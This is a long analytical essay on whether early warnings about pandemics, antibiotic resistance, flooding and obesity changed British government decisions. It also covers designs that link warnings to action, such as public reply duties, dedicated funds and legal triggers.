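We can test whether any warning changed decisions with the check suggested for the Finnish parliament's resolutions, which looks for a change in a budget, a law or an official's instructions. This takes a lot of work, and most studies of government foresight use an easier method. Pandemics, antibiotic resistance, flooding and obesity are good test cases because British governments had a clear warning of each years ahead and acted afterwards. It is harder to establish whether they acted because of the warning.

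### What counts as influence

Researchers who study how governments use evidence, many of them following the American sociologist Carol Weiss, distinguish between direct, conceptual and symbolic use. Suppose a health minister receives a report on antibiotic resistance while her ministry has a plan to close some hospital laboratories. The use is direct if she keeps them open because of the report. It is conceptual if she closes them anyway but starts to see resistance as a problem of farming and drug prices as well as of prescribing, which may affect another decision years later. It is symbolic if she had already decided to keep them open and quotes the report in her speech.

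Symbolic use has some value, since a quotable report may help a minister win an argument with the finance ministry. But it doesn't show that the warning changed anything, and counting citations doesn't distinguish it from direct use.

A hypothetical example shows why a citation is weak evidence that a report changed a decision. Suppose one report in five changes a decision, and officials cite 80% of those reports but also 60% of the rest, because citing a report is easy. Out of 100 reports, they cite 16 influential ones and 48 others, so a cited report has a 25% chance of having changed a decision, compared with 20% for all reports. A researcher could instead look for more specific evidence, such as a figure or measure in the decision that appeared in the report and in no earlier plan. If half of the influential reports and only 5% of the others meet this test, that leaves 10 influential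 reports and 4 others, and the chance rises to 71%.

Interviewing the people involved has different faults. Many of them have reason to think well of the work, as in the Finnish interviews, so they may exaggerate its direct use. Interviews can also miss conceptual use, because a civil servant may absorb an idea from a workshop, use it three years later and believe it was her own.

Dated documents are better evidence because nobody can revise them afterwards. A researcher first establishes what the government planned before the warning, then looks for when the plan changed and whether the change matches something specific in the warning. Minutes and budget bids from those months can show what officials thought they were responding to. The researcher must also check for other causes, especially a disaster or an election between the warning and the decision.

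Comparing similar risks helps separate the effect of a warning from other causes. If one department handled two diseases in the same years and received a strong warning about only one, a new minister or a budget cut should have affected both. A difference in how it prepared for them is therefore more likely to come from the warning. No two risks are identical, so this comparison works best together with the documents.

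### What studies of government foresight find

Most of the general literature doesn't test whether warnings changed decisions. In *Strategic Foresight in Public Policy*, Habegger (2010) reviewed the British, Singaporean and Dutch programmes and found that foresight can contribute in two ways. It can give policymakers more systematic knowledge of trends, and it can get them to learn from one another, which may produce a shared view of where policy should go. The second contribution is close to conceptual use. Habegger also lists factors that help foresight succeed, but the review covers only three countries known for their foresight, so it can't show whether those factors were missing where foresight failed. A report on horizon scanning from BABS, Switzerland's civil protection office, draws on the same three countries, so agreement between the two shouldn't count as independent support.

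Two Dutch researchers, Martijn van der Steen and Mark van Twist, object to the emphasis on direct use. In *Beyond use* (2012) they argue that evaluators should ask how well foresight fits the organisation it is for, as well as whether a policy document used its findings. Their later study of Dutch policy organisations focuses on "boundary work", which means translating between people who study the future and people who write policy. Their objection is reasonable, since foresight staff often aim to change how colleagues think, but it also makes failure harder to detect. A unit whose reports changed no decision in ten years could still say that it had improved thinking, and somebody would have to show what had improved.

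Later comparisons cover more countries with similar methods. The EU Institute for Security Studies used desk research and interviews with professionals in government, universities and think tanks, and acknowledged that foresight is scattered across departments and not always public. A study for the Government Office for Science examined eight countries through a literature review, interviews and a workshop with leading practitioners, including people who had built foresight systems. The OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) is based on literature and consultations with experts from bodies such as Policy Horizons Canada, Estonia's Foresight Centre and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures. These experts know how a foresight unit works, but they have the same interest in its success.

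Practitioners have noticed the shortage of strong studies, and a task force of the Association of Professional Futurists surveyed the association's members on their capacity for evaluation and assembled methods for them to use. According to BetterEvaluation's *How well do we think about the future*, evaluating foresight resembles evaluating any other programme in many respects, which suggests that the shortage isn't mainly a technical problem. *How to evaluate futures work and foresight*, from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, recommends that evaluators consider skills as well as reports, including individuals' awareness of possible developments and how that awareness influences decisions. Van der Steen and van der Duin (2012), in *Learning ahead of time*, add that evaluation may increase trust in foresight units' work, which gives the units a reason to welcome it.

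The general evaluations offer plausible advice on how to run foresight but rather little evidence that it changes decisions. Hanretty and Koskimaa's before-and-after comparison of Finnish speeches is more rigorous than any of them, but it measured speech rather than decisions. Evidence about decisions has to come from studying particular warnings.

### Pandemics: a warning that officials believed

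For more than a decade, British officials treated pandemic influenza as one of the gravest dangers to the country. The Department of Health published a UK-wide pandemic influenza strategy in 2011, and the government spent about £424 million stockpiling the antiviral drug Tamiflu between 2006 and 2013. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes that the country was ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

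In the classified risk assessment of 2019, the worst case for influenza was 820,000 deaths, while the worst case for any other new infectious disease was 200. The second figure was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, although SARS and its relative MERS had shown that dangerous new coronaviruses could emerge.

The influenza and SARS scenarios make a good comparison because the health department was responsible for both. Influenza got a strategy, a stockpile and a three-day national exercise. For SARS, the official risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan, but the government didn't provide it when Hallett asked, and she is not satisfied that it ever existed. No exercise tested a pandemic-scale outbreak of any disease other than influenza.

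Preparation therefore followed the assessment closely, which suggests that officials used it directly. But experts throughout the Western world ranked influenza first, and their view may have produced both the figures and the preparations. Either way, officials listened to the warning they were given. The failure was in assessment, the second link of the chain, so a stronger connection between assessors and ministers would have delivered the wrong figures sooner without correcting them.

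The later links also failed, as the aftermath of Exercise Cygnus shows. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in the exercise, which simulated an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise report found that the UK's plans and capability couldn't cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons.

In February 2017 a sub-committee of the National Security Council discussed the threat of pandemic influenza. Theresa May, then Prime Minister, noted that it was the greatest risk the country faced. The sub-committee agreed to consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home to slow the virus, to plan for several types of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Governments had to improvise much the same measures in 2020. But the exercise's main conclusion is missing from the minutes, and a new Pandemic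 Flu Readiness Board left all three ideas out of the work plan it drew up in April.

By August, the official in charge of civil contingencies was writing that the programme lacked resources. The sub-committee never met again after that February. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials on Operation Yellowhammer prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. In June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

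The dates only partly support the several witnesses who blamed Yellowhammer for the board's delays. The board had promised to finish by early 2018, but ministers were asking for another 12 months in April 2018, well before the year-long gap in its meetings. Ministers also told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had given the government about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and better knowledge of supply chains.

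Some of the board's work did influence a decision, because officials drew on the draft pandemic bill in its plan when they wrote the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the board's existence may also have done some harm. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him, because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". This is an unusual kind of symbolic use, in which setting up a body to act on a warning took the place of acting on it.

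Germany makes a useful comparison because its analysts correctly chose a coronavirus for their scenario. The federal government included the scenario, about an imaginary virus called Modi-SARS, in a report to the Bundestag, the German parliament, dated 3 January 2013. In the scenario, the virus spread in three waves over three years, while people waited for a vaccine, and killed about 7.5 million people in Germany. The analysts rated this "conditionally likely", which on their scale meant once in 100 to 1,000 years.

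When Covid-19 arrived, opposition parties asked what had become of the analysis. In a 2020 Bundestag paper, the left-wing party Die Linke asked which institutions had received it and exactly what happened next. The right-wing AfD asked about corrective measures, which the government addressed in its *Korrekturmaßnahmen zum Bevölkerungsschutz in Pandemiefällen*. Members of parliament still had to ask these questions seven years after receiving the report, which had come to them as a notification that obliged nobody to reply.

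Germany rewrote its pandemic plan, but the federal government attributed this to experience with the 2009 swine flu and to crisis exercises, including one on an influenza pandemic. Disaster protection is also mainly the job of the 16 federal states, so they, rather than the federal government that wrote the analysis, would have had to act on much of it. The federal government didn't decide to build a national reserve of protective equipment until June 2020. Germany had fewer deaths per person than Britain in the first wave, but it also had more intensive care beds and laboratories, most of which it had for reasons unrelated to the analysis.

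Britain and Germany together suggest that a correct assessment isn't enough to change decisions. Britain made incomplete preparations for the disease its assessors had described. Germany's assessors described something much closer to the disease that came, but it is hard to find a decision that changed as a result.

The same method can follow a single recommendation over time. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, was uneasy about relying on one worst-case scenario. The Royal Academy of Engineering raised the same concern in 2021, as did Hallett in 2024. The governments of the UK had six months to respond to Hallett, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published her update on their responses in January 2025. If British officials adopt multiple scenarios from 2027, as they are considering, all three could claim credit, 17 years after Hine raised the problem.

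### Antibiotic resistance: one review, several outcomes

The dates suggest that the government wrote its plan for antimicrobial resistance before the risk entered the national risk register. The Chief Medical Officer, Sally Davies, called for resistance to be added to the register in March 2013, and the government published its first five-year strategy that September. The strategy was two years old by the time the 2015 register described an outbreak that might kill 80,000 people.

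Officials took resistance off the matrix in 2022, and this made no obvious difference either. The government published its third five-year plan on schedule in May 2024. The register seems to have recorded a concern that the health department already had. It may have helped in other ways, such as by making local emergency planners aware of the problem, but it probably did not cause the plans.

Jim O'Neill's review for the government, completed in 2016, is a better test case because its recommendations were specific enough to check whether they were carried out. Three of them had very different outcomes.

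The review proposed a numerical limit on antibiotics for livestock, and the government adopted a target of 50 milligrams per kilogram of animal by 2018. Farmers reached it two years early. The next target was a further cut of 25% between 2016 and 2020. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government is addressing antimicrobial resistance* (2025), the country narrowly missed it, with a cut of 22.6%, and met it in 2021. The environment department spent only about £16 million on resistance over four years and relied on persuading vets and farmers to act voluntarily. Of the four cases, this is the closest to direct use, although pressure from supermarkets and European rules probably helped.

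O'Neill also argued that drug companies should earn a return on a new antibiotic without having to sell much of it. The health service has since tested a flat yearly payment for two antibiotics, and the National Audit Office puts the cost of the first contracts at about £1.9 billion over 16 years. This is a large and binding change in how the state buys medicines, but it may do little about the threat, because Britain is only 3% of the world market and companies remain free not to invest.

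According to the review, it was crucial that doctors test patients before prescribing. The 2019 plan set a target to report how many prescriptions were supported by a test. NHS England advised that this could not be measured reliably, and the 2024 plan dropped the target.

The UK met only one of the five domestic targets in its 2019 plan, the one for livestock. The government wanted drug-resistant infections in people to fall by 10% between 2018 and 2025, but by 2023 they had risen by 13% in England. It aimed to halve a group of serious bloodstream infections that patients catch in health care, but reduced them only slightly. People's use of antibiotics was supposed to fall by 15% and also fell only slightly. The plan contained 128 other commitments for the health and environment departments, none with an explicit deadline, and the departments had completed seven by January 2024.

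The plan fared better when judged as a document. An academic review of 114 countries' plans ranked it third, behind those of Norway and the United States. But rankings of this kind don't measure whether a plan prevents infections.

Spending is also ambiguous evidence. The government spent about £567 million directly on tackling resistance between 2020 and 2024, but £417 million of that was health department spending on research and international aid. That work may help later, but it wouldn't be expected to reduce infections in English hospitals within four years.

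The health department blames overambitious targets and the pandemic. Covid-19 did take staff away from the programme and distort the figures, and nobody knows how many infections there would have been without the plan. But the 2024 plan addresses the failure mostly by lowering the targets. It aims to hold infections at their 2019–20 level, which officials consider very challenging as the population ages. The National Audit Office finds it unclear whether meeting some of the new targets would bring the country closer to the government's vision of containing resistance by 2040.

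The audit prompted a Public Accounts Committee hearing, *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), held in March 2025 with O'Neill and a hospital microbiologist as witnesses. The progress report on the UK government's *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* also repeats the auditors' recommendations. By September 2025, the UK government rated 63 of the new plan's 102 items as on track, 18 as not yet started, 13 as at risk, 6 as complete and 2 as cancelled. One year is too short to judge the plan, and "on track" is the government's own rating, though a later audit can check it.

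Conceptual use also has limits here. Surveys found that 90% of the British public knew antibiotics were becoming less effective, but only 49% knew that they don't work against viruses, which is the fact that would change what people did at the doctor's. Among health workers, the share who answered a set of questions about antibiotics correctly rose from 59% in 2019 to 62% in 2024.

### Flooding: a forecast and then a flood

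In April 2004 the British government's Foresight programme published *Future Flooding*, which looked up to a century ahead. The researchers combined climate projections with four scenarios for how society might develop, and the risk grew in all four. The number of people at high risk of river and coastal flooding would rise from 1.6 million to between 2.3 and 3.6 million by the 2080s, and yearly damage would increase about twentyfold in the worst scenario. The researchers also compared ways of reducing the risk, so readers could see roughly how much it would cost to respond or to wait.

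The project had an intended user in government from the beginning, because the minister responsible for floods sponsored it. Three months after publication, his department, Defra, began a consultation on a new strategy, *Making Space for Water*, which used the findings and favoured giving rivers room over simply building higher walls. The strategy's long horizon and use of scenarios are more specific evidence of the project's influence than its timing, since Defra must have been planning a strategy already. In 2009 the Environment Agency went further and estimated how much England would need to spend on flood defences up to 2035.

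Spending is harder to attribute to a warning. On 2 July 2007 the environment secretary, Hilary Benn, announced that England's annual flood management budget would rise from about £600 million to £800 million by 2010–11. Severe floods had hit Hull and Sheffield a week earlier, so the increase may have been a response to them rather than to the foresight warning three years before.

The announcement was part of a spending review that had been under way for months, so the floods can't be the whole explanation. Defra's bids to the Treasury from before 25 June 2007 would be the decisive evidence. If Defra had already requested £800 million and used the Foresight figures to justify it, there would be a strong case that the project influenced the decision. If the £800 million figure appeared only in the last week of June, there would be a stronger case for the flooding in Hull.

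Later events suggest that the floods influenced decisions more than the projections did. After more floods in July 2007, a review by Michael Pitt led to the Flood and Water Management Act 2010, which gave county councils and the Environment Agency clearer duties. The coalition government that took office in 2010 cut spending, but ministers provided an extra £270 million after the floods of winter 2013–14. The budget fell in a dry period and rose in a wet one, although the projections for the 2080s hadn't changed much.

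*Floods as Catalysts for Policy Change* (2005), a study of earlier English floods, suggests how to reconcile the two explanations. Clare Johnson, Sylvia Tunstall and Edmund Penning-Rowsell examined the floods of 1947, 1953, 1998 and 2000, and found that a flood mostly speeds up ideas already in circulation. On this view, the Foresight project helped determine what the government would do once floods prompted it to act. Foresight can influence policy this way only when a threat produces occasional events such as floods, so it won't work for a threat that gets worse without precursor events, or with events that nobody connects.

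### Obesity: rapid agreement and rising weight

The same programme published *Tackling Obesities* in October 2007. The report estimated that, if trends continued, 60% of men and 50% of women in Britain would be obese by 2050, which would cost society nearly £50 billion a year. The researchers mapped how more than 100 factors that affect weight, from food prices to street layout, influence each other. They concluded that people gain weight largely because of their surroundings and that no single measure would be enough.

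The government responded within three months. In January 2008 it published *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*, a strategy for England that was explicitly based on the Foresight findings and came with £372 million over three years. By the weak test of citations, this warning is the most successful of the four. It also passes part of the stronger test, because the strategy covered planning, transport and food companies as well as the health service, as the map implied it should.

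The dates should be read with caution. Ministers had set a target for child obesity in 2004, and they adopted a new one the month the Foresight report came out. So they were already looking for a policy, and the report gave them a way to organise it. The £372 million also ran out in 2011, and by then a different government was in office that preferred voluntary agreements with food companies.

In *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?* (2021), Dolly Theis and Martin White reviewed government policy over a much longer period. They collected 14 strategies from 1992 to 2020, containing 689 policies, and checked each policy against seven criteria for whether it could be put into practice. Only 8% met all seven, and 29% met none. About a quarter came with a plan for monitoring or evaluation, and 9% gave a cost or a budget. Most relied on individuals to change their behaviour instead of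 changing their surroundings, and governments repeatedly proposed similar policies.

This document review shows how governments wrote policies, not how each one turned out. It wasn't designed to test the Foresight project, but researchers could use the same 689 policies to do that. If the project had changed how officials thought, the share of policies aimed at people's surroundings should have risen after 2007 and stayed higher under later governments.

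The clearest example of a policy that changes surroundings is the tax on sugary drinks, which the Treasury announced in 2016 and introduced in 2018. Manufacturers responded by cutting the sugar in their drinks. The tax fits the Foresight analysis well, but the announcement came nine years after it and followed a separate scientific report on sugar and a prominent campaign by the chef Jamie Oliver. We can therefore reasonably credit the project with conceptual use at most.

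About 24% of adults in England were obese in 2007 and 29% in 2022, a smaller increase than predicted. The project forecast that 36% of men aged 21 to 60 would be obese by 2015, but the actual figure for men of all ages was about 27%. Policy may explain the gap, but it is at least as likely that the researchers extended a steep trend that was already flattening. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

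### Which warnings moved decisions

It helps to compare individual warnings instead of whole cases, because parts of the same report had different fates.

| Warning | What it asked for | Who could do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | A plan and a drug stockpile | Health department | Done, with large gaps |
| Other new diseases | Little, as the estimate was 200 deaths | Health department | No UK-wide plan |
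| Antibiotics in livestock | A numerical limit | Vets and farmers, with Defra | Targets met, one a year late |
| Paying for new antibiotics | A different kind of contract | Health service | Contracts signed |
| Tests before prescribing | A new habit for thousands of doctors | No single body | Target dropped |
| Flooding | Long-term investment | Defra and the Treasury | More money, mostly after floods |
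| Obesity | Change across the whole of society | No single body | A strategy, then a return to old policies |

The warnings that changed decisions came with a specific request to a body that could carry it out. How alarming they were seems to have mattered less. The obesity forecast was as frightening as the flood forecast and reached ministers just as easily, but a department can buy a flood wall, whereas nobody is in charge of all 100 factors on the obesity map. The analysis behind the map may be correct, but an accurate description of a slow threat can be harder to act on than a simplified one.

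Cost and opposition also matter. Farmers could cut their use of antibiotics without going out of business, and customers supported it. Food companies had far more to lose from a serious obesity policy. A recent disaster can overcome such resistance for a while, as the flood budget shows, but the resulting action tends to address a repeat of that disaster. Swine flu, for example, helped produce a strategy for influenza.

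The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, covers more than 30 hazards, mostly chemicals and technologies. For each, it compares when someone first gave a credible warning with when authorities acted. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't introduce its first rules on the dust until 1931 or ban the remaining uses of asbestos until 1999.

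One of its cases is a 1969 recommendation by a British committee under Michael Swann that farmers stop using medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster. The government accepted part of this, and the European Union banned the last antibiotics used for growth in 2006. Swann's request was as definite as O'Neill's and went to a government that could have acted on it, so a definite request to the right body isn't enough. Farmers and drug companies disputed the evidence for decades. Much of that argument was over by the time O'Neill wrote, 47 years after Swann, which may be part of why he got a quick result.

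The case of the gases that damage the ozone layer supports the pattern better. Two chemists warned about them in 1974, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. Responding to the warning required only one change, a small number of companies made the gases, and substitutes were within reach. In 1985, scientists also reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a shock that came at the right time.

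This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the agency chose its cases in a similar way, looking for hazards that turned out to be real and that authorities had handled late. The four British cases are also famous, and people remember the Cygnus exercise and the Modi-SARS scenario because a pandemic followed. Dozens of other exercises and scenarios from those years concern events that haven't happened, so there are no inquiries into them. Picking cases after the event makes neglected warnings look more obviously right than they did at the time.

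The second volume of *Late lessons* tries to correct for this. In it, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless. They accepted only four as false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. This suggests that governments rarely act on a warning that proves groundless, but it is weak evidence of how often warnings prove groundless, since most false ones never lead to regulation.

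The opposite bias may be just as large. When a warning works, there is no disaster to explain and usually no inquiry with the power to demand the minutes. British inspectors' repeated success in catching the hornet is on record only because they count the nests. Operation Yellowhammer prepared for a no-deal Brexit that never took place, and it now appears in the Covid-19 evidence chiefly as a distraction. If the government had carried out the 2017 plans and a smaller epidemic had followed, people might well have said that it had overreacted to Cygnus.

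A fairer sample would start from warnings rather than disasters. A study could list the recommendations of every project the Foresight programme completed between, for example, 2002 and 2012, and trace them through later documents whether or not a disaster followed. The sample would include the projects on floods and obesity, but also a 2006 project on detecting infectious diseases, which looked 10 to 25 years ahead and which few people mentioned when a pandemic came.

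## Designing the link between warning and action

The British warnings that changed decisions contained a specific request to a body that could carry it out. A government can try to arrange this in advance by giving somebody a budget, a duty to answer warnings, or a threshold at which they must act. Whether these arrangements help depends on why known threats go unanswered, and politicians' lack of will is only part of the explanation.

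### Why recipients discount warnings

*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto) treats the warning-response gap as a problem of persuasion and examines when a warning of violent conflict gets foreign policymakers to pay attention, change their minds and act. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) argues that earlier research put too much weight on political will and didn't separate signs of danger from warnings. A rise in a hospital's infection statistics is a sign, and it becomes a warning when someone tells the health minister what it is likely to lead to. Looking back, people often count signs as warnings. Writers on the Rwandan genocide describe plentiful early warnings, but according to *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (Meyer, 2016), many of these were vague or not very credible.

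Ministers hear many warnings, most of which come with a request for money. They learn to look for the interest behind a claim, so an honest expert can look like another lobbyist. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, found that the most effective warners had often earned a decision-maker's personal trust and been right before. They also knew what the decision-maker cared about, shared the same broad political outlook and accepted some risk to their careers. The role of shared outlook is a problem for anyone designing a warning body, because it has nothing to do with whether a warning is true, and a minister who relies on it will hear less from people who are likely to disagree.

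Meyer also advises warners to state how likely the harm is, when it might come and how large it would be, and to recommend something the recipient can do today. The Covid-19 model from Imperial College London probably persuaded British ministers partly because it showed how deaths might develop under each policy they were discussing. Slow threats are harder to present this way because nobody can give a date for them. A warner can also lose credibility by recommending something politically unthinkable, as lockdowns at first were in Britain.

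Even a credible and specific warning can fail if acting on it isn't worthwhile for the recipient. Suppose a £500 million measure would prevent a £10 billion disaster that has a 20% chance of happening. The expected benefit is £2 billion, four times the cost. But if only a tenth of that benefit would come before the next election, a minister who looks no further ahead would count only £200 million. Better evidence might double the estimated chance of disaster to 40%, but the benefit before the election would then be £400 million, still less than the cost. To change this minister's decision, someone would have to reduce the cost of acting or make it more embarrassing to refuse.

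Past false alarms make persuasion even harder. In 2009 the World Health Organization correctly judged how far swine flu would spread, but was slow to recognise and say that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu. Many countries overreacted. Critics accused the British government of overreacting, and Meyer suggests officials still remembered this in 2020. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical study of how a public agency should issue warnings, describes the resulting dilemma, in which the agency wants people to respond today but also needs them to believe the next warning.

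Some scepticism about official warnings is justified. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, and training that short is something any warning unit could try.

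Meyer points out that nobody knows whether governments overreact or underreact more often. He suspects that both errors have the same causes: institutions learn the wrong lesson from the last incident, each office watches only one kind of threat, and officials already want a particular outcome. These are hypotheses based on six pilot cases. But if he is right, a reform that only makes governments quicker to act will replace some missed threats with costly false alarms. He also warns that beyond some point there would be more warnings than anyone could respond to.

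### Ekengren's eight strategies

Ekengren came to the problem through interviews about Covid-19. Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* reports that Swedish officials had facts and figures on the virus's spread in other countries but didn't act until it affected their own daily work. The eight strategies Ekengren published in February 2026 are mostly ways to make leaders feel a threat sooner.

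| Strategy | What a government would do | What it mainly provides |
|---|---|---|
| Put a price on inaction | Estimate the cost of the acute crisis from known damage at home or nearby | Attention |
| Set goals and budgets | Adopt yearly and multi-year goals with their own money | Resources |
| Embed researchers | Make them full partners in civil service teams | Legitimacy and attention |
| Empower champions | Give committed staff political backing and long contracts | Resources |
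| Use the aftermath of a shock | Fix new policies and institutions in place while the public is watching | Attention |
| Keep memories alive | Remind people of past disasters and known weaknesses | Attention, some detection |
| Learn from others | Treat disasters abroad as a reason to act at home | Attention, some detection |
| Make the risk real | Use models and images to show citizens the consequences | Attention |

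Only two of the eight recommendations have much to do with noticing a threat, which fits the 2021 book's finding that experts already understood the threats. Ekengren doesn't test the recommendations. The history of British flood spending supports the advice to act in the aftermath of a shock, although a government that acts at the height of public alarm may also do too much. Part of the advice on champions is to elect visionary leaders, which is outside civil servants' control.

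None of the strategies sets a threshold at which somebody must act. The regional officials who published the text comment that it could help governments agree on indicators and thresholds for early action. Early action would then depend less on a leader's imagination.

### A duty to answer in public

Britain's Climate Change Committee is the world's oldest independent climate advisory body, and more than 40 countries now have such a body. It reports on the government's progress every summer. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the minister to lay a response before Parliament by 15 October, though the minister can extend the deadline by order. The committee also recommends carbon budgets, which are legal caps on emissions over five years. Under the Act, ministers must consider this advice but need not follow it. If they choose a different figure, they must publish their reasons.

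The duty has produced many replies but few firm commitments. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) classified the government's replies to 592 of the committee's recommendations from 2009 to 2020. The government accepted 23% of them, or about 136, and very few in full. In the study's abstract, the 2% accepted in full seems to be a share of those 136, or about three recommendations. In the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*, it reads more like a share of all 592, or about 12.

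In one study, the government was nearly five times as likely to accept a committee's repeated recommendations on adapting to climate change as its new ones. This is encouraging for warnings about slow threats, which scans that look for new issues tend to drop. But the study measured whether the government accepted recommendations in writing, not whether it acted on them. The committee may have repeated some recommendations because the government kept agreeing to them and doing nothing.

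Recommendations for cutting emissions were over four times as likely to succeed if they covered several sectors. That seems to contradict the advice to name a clear addressee and a single action, which Dudley and colleagues also give. A broad recommendation may be easier for a minister to accept because it commits no particular department. Dudley and colleagues call for research into what happened to the accepted recommendations, which could test this explanation.

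In *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) analysed every mention of the committee's work in Parliament from 2008 to 2018 to see how politicians used it. All the major parties used its analysis, often to hold the government to account or argue for more ambitious policy. The researchers found little evidence that ministers used it merely to justify decisions they had already made. Mentions in Parliament are evidence of influence on debate rather than on decisions, but a public reply gives members of parliament something specific to challenge.

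That study covers a period of unusual agreement between the parties. Parliament's Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concludes in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the British consensus on climate has broken down. Even so, that June the government followed the Climate Change Committee's advice and adopted a target of cutting emissions by 87% from 1990 levels by 2040 (Beament, *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040*). The Climate Change Committee has had less success with the measures needed to reach such targets. Its progress report the same month found that the government was moving too slowly (Environmental Audit Committee, *Progress on climate change mitigation*, 2026).

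A stricter duty would require the minister to accept or reject each recommendation, and to explain why if rejecting it or set a date for acting on it if accepting. Ministers could still give poor reasons, but they could no longer reply without taking a position.

### An owner with money

Someone has to be responsible for acting on the reply. *Anticipatory Governance* (2026), a flow chart from the McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank, begins with the questions of whether a protocol exists for a new signal and whether an institution is responsible for it. For most chronic risks in Britain, the published analysis doesn't state whether an institution is responsible.

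Assigning an owner doesn't by itself ensure that a warning leads to action. The government failed to act on the Climate Change Committee's adaptation advice even though it came with targets and clear ownership, according to the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *ESNZ Committee sets deadlines for Government action on the effects of climate*. The MPs blame a structure that doesn't work across departments or hold anyone to account. A minister responsible for adaptation, for example, can't order the transport department to rebuild a railway embankment.

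A dedicated fund can give the department responsible for a threat some influence over other departments. If the health department held a fund for antibiotic resistance, it could pay for tests on farms, which would give the environment department a reason to cooperate. A fund also prevents the minister from spending money set aside for the threat on a more popular cause. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had ministers' agreement and a work plan, but its officials soon reported that they lacked resources. A fund would have to survive a change of government, which the obesity strategy's money did not.

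### A trigger worked through

A trigger is an indicator value, fixed in advance, at which a named body must act or explain why it does not. American bank regulators have used one since the early 1990s. If a bank's tangible equity, roughly the owners' money in the bank, falls to 2% of its assets or less, regulators must normally take the bank over within 90 days or document why another course is better. Congress introduced the rule after regulators had let many insolvent savings banks stay open, which made the eventual losses larger.

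The evidence on this trigger is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the rules hadn't prevented large losses to the deposit insurance fund. The rules gave regulators a clear duty to act, but the trigger was a bank's capital, which falls only after its loans have gone bad, so the warning came late. The auditors recommended considering other indicators as well.

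A hypothetical trigger for antibiotic resistance in England could work like this:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The health security agency's yearly estimate of severe drug-resistant infections |
| Threshold | More than 5% above the 2018 level |
| Who must act | The health secretary |
| Deadline | Within 60 days, lay funded measures before Parliament, or a refusal with reasons |
| If the health secretary refuses | A parliamentary committee holds a public hearing within 30 days, and the House of Commons votes on the refusal |
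| If there is no answer | A reserve of £50 million goes to infection control in hospitals |

Resistant infections in England were 13% above their 2018 level by 2023, so this trigger would have fired by then. The health secretary could still have refused to do more, and the government might have lowered its targets, as it did in 2024. But it would first have had to defend that choice in a vote. The baseline should be a year before the pandemic, because the 2020 figure was unusually low.

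A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. Suppose chance alone moves each yearly estimate of resistance up or down with a standard deviation of 2%, independently of the year before. If resistance doesn't change, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 82% with a threshold 2% above the baseline and 6% with a threshold 5% above it. But if resistance grows by 2% a year, the lower threshold has a 92% chance of being crossed within two years, while the higher one has a 36% chance within two years and 82% within three. Waiting the extra year to avoid so many false alarms is probably reasonable for a measure like better infection control, but it might not be when the threat is hard to reverse.

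### A seat near power or independence from it

Meyer's findings on trust suggest putting a warning body close to the head of government, as Singapore has done. A head of government can also settle disputes between departments. But the body's staff would find it hard to question their employer's policies, as the European Commission's foresight staff do.

ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* favours independence from short-term electoral politics. In Japan, advisory bodies close to the government and to lobbyists lacked expertise in policy analysis and failed to win public trust, while politicians of all parties trust the British committee. Much of the evidence for independence comes from Averchenkova and her co-authors, who studied the British committee, so the paper adds little to their findings. The Japanese bodies also lacked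 both independence and expertise, and the lack of expertise would have hurt them even if they had been independent.

Independent bodies still rely on the government for money and appointments. Research Professional News' *Climate change advice under threat, report finds* (2018) describes a warning that lost funding and delays in recruiting experts could undermine the Climate Change Committee. Politicians of all parties were using the committee's work at the time. A fixed multi-year budget and a deadline for filling vacancies would make it harder for a government to weaken such a body without openly deciding to.

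### New Zealand's duty to look ahead

New Zealand made foresight a legal duty for the whole public service, then narrowed it six years later. Under the Public Service Act 2020, the head of each department had to publish a long-term insights briefing at least every three years. According to the Department of Corrections' *Long-Term Insights Briefing 2026* (2026), the briefings covered trends, risks and policy options, and officials wrote them independently of ministers. Ministers then had to present them to parliament, where committees could examine them, according to the news site Scoop.

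This system ended on 3 June 2026, when the New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (2026) came into force. Now only the head of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet must write a briefing, once in each three-year period. According to RNZ (2026), this reduces the number of briefings from 34 to one. The briefing must still be prepared independently of ministers, with public consultation on a draft. The department must also issue guidance to support long-term thinking elsewhere in the public service.

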